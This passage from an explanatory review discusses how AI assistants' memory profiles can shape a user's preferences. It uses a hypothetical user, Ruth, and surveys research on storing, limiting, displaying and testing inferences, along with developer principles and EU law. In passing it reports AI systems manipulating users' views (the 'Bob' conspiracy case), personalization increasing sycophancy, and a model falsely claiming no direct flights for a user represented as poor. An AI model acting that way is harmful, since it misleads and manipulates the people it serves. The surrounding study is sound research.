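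Sharma and colleagues had to distinguish distortion from genuine development when they looked for cases in which Claude had distorted someone's values. Their instructions list signs of distortion, such as a user who later feels "talked into" a moral position or resents having deferred to the AI. The user also has to connect the discomfort to something the AI said or did. These rules are a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but they depend on the user noticing the AI's influence and minding it. Ruth does neither, so she wouldn't count as harmed under these rules, whatever the assistant had done.

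#### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran treat an AI's influence on preferences as unavoidable and not bad in itself, and they define alignment as governing that influence. They divide preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. Ruth may want the relief of saying no, and also value giving residents a say in what the city builds. In their scheme, an assistant tries to improve its estimate of her well-being but can use only policies that meet certain conditions, which they call meta-preferences:

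- Inner coherence: her layers of preference don't remain in serious conflict.
- Reflective endorsement: looking back from the end, she wouldn't have preferred some readily available alternative.
- Bounded influence: her preferences stay within a set distance of where they would have gone under a baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity: the factual errors that feed her preferences don't grow.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the assistant is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

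Some of these are too easy to satisfy. Ruth's preferences would become coherent if she stopped caring what residents think. Reflective endorsement takes the standpoint of her final state of mind, and a fully converted Bob would pass that test. Preventing such cases therefore falls largely to bounded influence, which limits this distance at every step and in total:

- Δ(t) = d( E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀] )

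E[θₜ | π] is her average state of mind at time t under the assistant's policy, and d measures its distance from the average under the baseline. Because the formula compares averages, it can miss large effects. If an assistant were equally likely to make Ruth much bolder or much more timid, the average might not change. Kanwal and Tran sensibly allow the baseline to vary, so that a teaching system might be compared with a human tutor, but someone still has to choose it.

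Epistemic integrity and empowerment would help Ruth more. She may believe that she can't hold an audience's attention, although her workshop in May went well. An assistant that knew about the workshop could remind her of it without telling her what to want, and could offer to outline a talk as well as draft a refusal. Kanwal and Tran offer an untested starting point. They leave open how to measure preferences and how much influence is too much, and they don't claim that their conditions are the only correct ones.

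#### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training AI systems to meet a standard instead of an individual's preferences. They argue that much current training already does this, whatever developers call it. When annotators choose the more helpful or less harmful of two answers, they judge how well each answer meets a standard, and their personal wishes hardly matter. For a general assistant, the researchers suggest that the standard should be the ideal of a good assistant, who still has to learn what each user wants.

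In their account, a good assistant isn't overconfident about what a person wants and doesn't assume that her wishes in one setting apply in another. It accepts that some choices are hard, and helps her make an informed one without deciding which is best. It also lets her values change. It would be slow to turn Ruth's dislike of two presentations into a rule about conferences.

Roles settle some questions that preferences can't. We expect a speaking coach to push a client, and a secretary to send the reply the boss asked for. But a general assistant may be Ruth's coach in the morning and her secretary in the afternoon, and she may never have said which she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that a good assistant lets values change in "normatively acceptable" ways and doesn't manipulate them. This again requires telling legitimate influence from illegitimate, which they admit is difficult.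 They think society will have to decide what a good assistant is.

#### Anticipating what she wants

Even a well-behaved assistant could deprive Ruth of something by correctly predicting what she wants. Schiller and colleagues hold that people become who they are through their relations with others and with the world, so the self and its preferences aren't fixed. Part of this process is working out how their various wants and impulses fit together. An assistant that predicts what Ruth will want and acts first "intercepts" her initiative, so she does less of this work herself.

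Suppose the assistant has drafted the refusal before Ruth has decided how she feels about the panel, and the draft might match word for word what she would have written after a day's thought. Under every other answer discussed here, that would count in the assistant's favour. Schiller and colleagues think something is still missing because Ruth never had the day's thought, and they doubt that people can fully own actions an assistant planned for them by prediction. They warn of an "essentialist self 2.0", in which a system keeps feeding someone's existing preferences until that person finds it hard to realise they want something else. They also consider the opposite danger, a system that exploits how changeable people are to keep them engaged.

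Friends and human assistants also anticipate what we want, and on this theory we become ourselves through other people. Schiller and colleagues reply that an AI assistant has no position of its own and responds from within the user's perspective. But designers could make an assistant say what a friend might say, such as "You, nervous? You were great in May." Intercepting some decisions, such as which train to take, is also harmless because few people are shaped by them. The argument is more convincing for decisions like Ruth's, which she may later treat as evidence of what she is like. Schiller and colleagues offer it as a way of thinking about the problem and call for research into how large the effect is.

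### Where the answers part

Carroll and colleagues point out that the same set of numbers can describe both good and bad influence. A parent who makes a child stick at piano practice might change the child's view of it as completely as the system changed Bob's view of conspiracy content. Many people would approve of the parent and few would approve of the system, but a rule based only on the numbers would have to treat the two cases alike.

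The cases differ partly in whose standpoint we trust. The pianist now understands something she couldn't appreciate before, whereas Bob now believes things that are false. Ruth's case is harder because she isn't obviously mistaken in either March or October. Richard Pettigrew proposes giving weight to a person's past, present and future selves, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that it is unclear how to set the weights, and that a person is more than a collection of moments.

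The answers also differ on whether an assistant can stay neutral. If it can, a cautious company could ask it to leave Ruth as it found her. Natural shifts reward, the constrained objective and ParetoUD all depend on such a baseline. But drafting an acceptance or a refusal makes that answer easier to give, and drafting nothing favours whatever takes the least effort. If there is no neutral option, the company influences Ruth however it designs the assistant, and it can't defend itself by saying that it only follows her preferences.

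Finally, the answers differ on how far an assistant may try to improve someone who hasn't asked for it. A parent may insist that a child practice the piano, but Ruth is an adult who asked for help with an email. Under most of them, the assistant could ask her once whether she might enjoy the panel, and offer equal help with either reply. Suppose she says no and asks it to stop suggesting talks. If her present wishes have authority, it should stop. If its job is to keep her options open, it might mention a talk again next spring, when she may have changed her mind. Stopping could leave her with a preference that the assistant helped to create, while suggesting another talk would ignore her clear request.

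## Ways to limit a profile's influence, and what each costs

A company can weaken a profile's influence on Ruth without deciding whether to favor her March or her October preferences. It can store less about her, make less use of what it stores, let her see and change it, or test and train the assistant differently. Most of these measures make the assistant's memory less useful in some way, and researchers have mostly tested them on single answers or in single sessions.

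### What the assistant writes down

The assistant could store what Ruth said instead of what it concluded about her. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built software that separates the two. An observation is a detail taken from a message, and an inference is a further claim about the user, stored with a confidence score and links to the messages it is based on. In their example, a user asks for help with a sick-leave note and says she can still hand over her client work that night. The software infers, with 78 per cent confidence, that she may feel under pressure at work.

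If Ruth's profile stored only facts, it would record that she dreaded two presentations and that the figures for one were late. But each time the language model read those facts, it could still infer that she was anxious, and she would have no entry about anxiety to correct. If she did have an anxiety disorder and wanted the assistant to allow for it, she might have to explain it repeatedly.

A company could also check where a claim came from before storing it. In their study of invented claims, Sun and colleagues told the judging model what the user had asked for, but told it not to treat the request as evidence about the user. The same rule would prevent a line from the biography the assistant wrote for Ruth's department from being stored as a fact about her.

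Entries can also fade. MemoryBank, a memory system from 2024, uses a curve from research on human forgetting to decide what to keep. A simple version would halve an entry's weight every three months:

- weight = 0.5^(months since the evidence ÷ 3)

By October, Ruth's April remark would count for a quarter of what it did at first. But if every refusal the assistant drafted counted as new evidence, the entry would never fade. So expiry works only if the system discounts behaviour it helped produce. It also needs exceptions for entries that shouldn't fade, such as a nut allergy.

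Keeping contexts apart would stop a remark about work from shaping advice about a wedding speech. Many of the 18 people in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted something similar. One used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to remember family matters. But separation may also exclude useful evidence. Ruth mentioned her successful workshop while asking about room bookings, so a strict separation could keep it out of advice about speaking.

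#### Testing an entry before storing it

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *ConMem*, propose deciding whether to store a memory by simulating its effects. Their system invents three future requests. The memory should help with one, make no difference to another, and be risky to apply to the third, for instance because the request concerns somebody else. The system answers each request with and without the memory, and other model calls judge which answer is better and whether the memory caused the difference. The score is an average:

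- score = (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) / 3

A helpful effect on the relevant request scores +1, and a harmful one on the risky request scores −1.5. Suppose the entry "socially anxious" improves a reply to an invitation (+1), doesn't affect a spreadsheet question (0), and leads the assistant to treat Ruth's confident colleague as nervous (−1.5). The average is −0.17, so the system rejects the entry. If the entry had instead added an unnecessary personal touch to the third answer (−0.5), the average would be +0.17 and the system would store it.

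Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,079 memories that users in an earlier study had said an assistant should or should not keep. Their system kept 89 per cent of the wanted memories but also 61 per cent of the unwanted ones. It made the right decision 75 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for storing everything. It rejected only 38 per cent of the unwanted memories based on too much inference, the kind Ruth has. An older method rejected about 70 per cent of all the unwanted memories but also rejected a third of the wanted ones.

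Each decision also takes at least 14 calls to a model. And the test would miss Ruth's main problem, which no single answer reveals.

#### Rewording the question

For the Attribution Shield, a user-side safeguard, Dash and colleagues trained open models to predict what ChatGPT would store from a message, so that a tool could warn the user and suggest a less personal wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

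They tested the rewording on about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged that the new wording revealed less about the user in at least 94 per cent of cases, and human annotators thought the answers remained useful in 87 to 91 per cent. But the test didn't check whether ChatGPT would have stored less.

The approach suits questions with a general answer. But if Ruth asks how "someone" might reply to an invitation, the assistant can't take the late figures or the hostile chair into account, even in that conversation. She would also have to think about every message before sending it, which is a lot of effort when she just wants help with an email.

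### When an answer uses the profile

An assistant could store a lot about Ruth and use little of it. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models avoid overusing what they remember, with 1,700 questions about 20 simulated users. In one, a user who often talked about cooking asked how two web protocols differ. Other questions tested whether the model would agree with a mistake or keep bringing up the same interest. Adding a memory system lowered models' scores by 26 to 61 per cent.

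Better search would solve only part of this problem. The memory systems retrieved entries even when nothing stored was relevant, but some entries that misled the model closely resembled the question, as a memory of a dreaded presentation resembles a question about an invitation to speak. Hu and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for length, models gave remembered text more than twice as much attention as the question.

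They then tried five ways of filtering or condensing memories before the model answered. The strongest raised scores by up to 20 per cent but often reduced the model's recall and use of personal information, by as much as 8.5 per cent. The gentler ones preserved that ability but raised scores by less than 7 per cent. None came close to the scores of models without memory, but those models also lack useful details, such as the fact that Ruth is vegetarian.

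Changing the instructions would take less work. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), one prompt instructs the model not to force unrelated memories into an answer, while another instructs it always to look for ways to connect the question to the user, and to adapt its tone if no memory applies. Instructions to personalize may themselves increase sycophancy, as Jain and colleagues suspected, so a company should probably try wording like the first prompt's before building anything more elaborate.

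*Memadapter* (2026) sets conditions on each memory before the model sees the user's question. The model lists several kinds of task and determines how much the memory should count in each. For Ruth, the result might be "use this when she asks how to calm her nerves, but not when she is deciding whether to speak". Setting the conditions in advance makes it harder to invent a reason for using whatever is in the profile. But the list still has to include the right situations, and it might omit a panel discussion.

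An assistant could counter the narrowing of advice that Wang and colleagues measured by generating options without the profile and using the profile only to order them. Ruth would then see the panel listed below the poster. She would also get longer answers, and if she had asked the assistant to stop suggesting talks, it would be overriding a clear request by including them.

The assistant could also write a second answer without the profile and compare the two. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) uses this comparison to reward personalization, based on whether the answer with memory takes more account of the user's preferences. The comparison can also warn that the profile has changed the advice. If the answer without the profile outlines a talk and the answer with it declines the talk, the assistant could show Ruth both, or tell her which profile entry made the difference. This roughly doubles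 the work for each answer, so a company might reserve it for decisions that are hard to reverse. The comparison also doesn't show which answer is better, and a nervous tone in Ruth's message could still affect both.

### Letting people see and change the profile

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known dashboard of this kind. It used the probes on Llama 2 described earlier to display the model's running estimate of a user's age, gender, education and social class. Users could click on an estimate to lock it at another value and see the answer change.

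Nineteen people planned an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine with a chatbot that showed its guesses about them and let them change those guesses. After six messages, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time on average. Over all messages, they were right more often for men (70 per cent) than for women (59 per cent). Participants rated their wish to see the guesses at 6.1 out of 7, and nearly half used the controls to find biased answers. When one man set his social class to low, the chatbot cut his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. A woman got better answers by telling the chatbot she was a man, and was sad that the best settings didn't match who she was.

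Most of the participants were students or researchers, and the model is now old. But the study shows that a dashboard, unlike a list of saved memories, can let people see how an assumption affects the answer, even if the system never wrote that assumption down.

In a newer test, Monteiro and colleagues used software to draw inferences about 18 people from their own ChatGPT histories. These inferences may differ from what ChatGPT itself infers. The participants rated 215 of them and considered 77 per cent accurate. They were mostly curious rather than upset, and their average comfort rating was 4 out of 5. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Discomfort was greatest when an inference was both intrusive and surprising.

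They wanted different remedies for different problems:

- They wanted to correct an inference that was wrong, such as a lasting interest in acting that the software had inferred from a class assignment.
- They wanted to restrict who could use an inference that was accurate but private. They were much less comfortable with advertisers having it than with the company that runs the assistant.
- They wanted an inference that was useful only for one task to expire with the task.

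A single switch that turns memory off can't do any of this. Asking people to approve every inference would, but they would soon tire of it. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, call such effort unpaid labour that benefits the company, and note that it may fall hardest on minorities, whom the default settings fit worst. People may also be reluctant to overrule a system they see as the expert on them, as an earlier study of personality profiles found.

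#### When showing an inference makes it a label

Letting Ruth see the entry "socially anxious" in her profile could make it more influential than it was while hidden, if people respond to visible profiles as they did to adverts that seemed to reflect their browsing.

Some comments in the two studies support this worry. One of Monteiro and colleagues' participants read that she might be socially isolated and responded, "Oh, my God, it knows." Another said the tool revealed things about his life he might not have noticed in his own chat logs. Both treated a model's guess as a discovery about themselves, though they may have learned something true. A participant in the 2024 study worried about a man whose friends mock him as feminine and who then sees a chatbot classify him as female. These remarks are only hints, because neither study measured people's self-descriptions before and after.

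Showing Ruth the evidence behind her profile may be a better compromise than hiding the profile, because a hidden profile would still shape the advice she gets. She can check a statement like "You mentioned dreading two presentations", and it may remind her that the figures were late, whereas "You are anxious" gives her a ready-made explanation. Snyder and Swann's noise experiment gives some reason to expect the first wording to do less harm, because it describes two occasions instead of her character.

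None of these studies compared the two. Monteiro and colleagues showed each inference with its supporting messages, and participants used the messages to work out what had gone wrong and what to correct. That suggests evidence helps people challenge a description, but not that it stops them from adopting one. Evidence can also mislead if the assistant chooses it badly. If the assistant shows Ruth the two presentations she dreaded but leaves out the successful workshop, she could conclude for herself that she is anxious.

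An interface can also describe the chatbot instead of the user. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, 2025) tested one that predicts a custom chatbot's personality from its internal activations. People had misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the study could analyse, so the interface could give them new information. A similar display could show Ruth that her assistant is being unusually gentle today, without labelling her fragile. But the interface also increased people's trust, which is good only if the chatbot is trustworthy.

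### Testing and training the assistant

Before releasing an assistant, a company can give it the same request with different profiles and compare the answers. Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison by pushing a model's internal activations towards opposite kinds of user, such as rich and poor, and asking 30 questions for each attribute. GPT-4 could match the answers to the intended kind of user at least 93 per cent of the time. In one case, the model initially offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but claimed there were no direct flights when the researchers made it represent the user as poor.

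For Ruth's assistant, a tester could send the conference invitation 100 times with the entry "socially anxious" and 100 times with "at ease in front of groups":

- effect of the entry = share of refusals with "socially anxious" − share with "at ease in front of groups"

If the assistant drafted 80 refusals in the first set and 20 in the second, the effect would be 60 percentage points. Because the test needs no volunteers, nobody has to live with a false description, but the test also can't show whether the refusals would change anyone.

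It also leaves open which differences are acceptable. One man in Chen and colleagues' study kept getting suggestions of dresses and would have welcomed a more stereotypically masculine answer. A sensible rule might let a profile change the tone and order of suggestions, but not the facts or which options appear. The Hawaii answer breaks that rule, and so does an answer that leaves out the panel.

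Training is harder to fix. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* aims to learn how people want assistants to use memories, which should help with irrelevant personal remarks. But people comparing answers can miss a problem that takes months to develop, as happened with Ruth's memos. A company could ask her again later, showing her what she had declined and what became of it. This would catch some regrets, but it would cost more, and her answers would arrive too late for quick retraining. It would also depend on the judgement of someone the assistant may have changed, which is why Bob's final approval was a poor guide. A company could reduce that problem by also checking evidence outside the chat, such as whether users who wanted to speak in public are doing so.

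### What developers have promised

Developers' published principles address some of this, though usually without mentioning profiles. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it wants AI that people can understand and help shape. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes balancing user autonomy against the risk of facilitating harm. Autonomy there mainly concerns what a user may ask for and discuss. Ruth's assistant never refuses her anything, so it could fully respect her autonomy in this sense and still influence what she comes to want.

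On dependence, the October 2025 version of the Model Spec added a section on supporting people's ties to the wider world, including for users who treat the assistant as a companion. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection and tells Claude not to encourage reliance that isn't in the person's interest. It also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. This disclosure test is useful for Ruth's drafts. The assistant could easily tell her, "I wrote a refusal because I have you down as anxious," and she might reply that she'd like to see the other version. The reflection test is weaker, because by October she might endorse the help.

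OpenAI's rules for memory are more specific, and exclude trivial and short-lived details as well as the sensitive ones mentioned earlier. Yet Dash and colleagues found sensitive details, most often about health, in the saved memories of 54 per cent of participants, so written rules evidently need to be checked against what the system stores.

### What the law covers

If Ruth lives in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) almost certainly covers the inferences in her profile, because it applies to any information relating to an identifiable person. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data, so an opinion about someone can count. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the legal definition to memories, and it found personal data in only 28 per cent of them. That seems much too low for entries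 attached to a named account.

Ruth can therefore ask for a copy of her data, as Dash and colleagues' participants did. She can also have inaccurate data corrected and, in many circumstances, have data erased or object to profiling. These rights work well for a wrong job title but less well for a label like "socially anxious", because she and the company may disagree about what would make it inaccurate. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that the law protects people poorly against inferences. They proposed a "right to reasonable inferences", which would require companies to justify certain high-risk inferences in advance.

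The entry might get stronger protection if it counts as health data, which companies may process only on limited grounds such as explicit consent. The court ruled in 2022 that information can count as sensitive even if it only indirectly reveals something sensitive. Whether "socially anxious" describes a health condition or a temperament is debatable. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but that probably won't help Ruth, because she reads and sends each refusal herself.

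The EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. An assistant that used a disabled user's profile to push her into ruinous purchases could fall under either ban. Ruth's assistant probably falls under neither, since it deceives nobody and a missed conference is unlikely to count as significant harm.

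The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt offers a more direct answer to Ruth's problem. She argued in 2019 that privacy should protect what no computation can capture about a person. Because the same person can be modelled in several ways, she wanted the builders of profiling systems to explore alternative models and let the people affected contest them. Ruth's assistant might then hold both "socially anxious" and "dislikes presenting figures she doesn't trust", and draft a reply to the conference from each. That would take more computing and more of Ruth's time, but the second draft might accept the invitation and ask when the figures will be ready.
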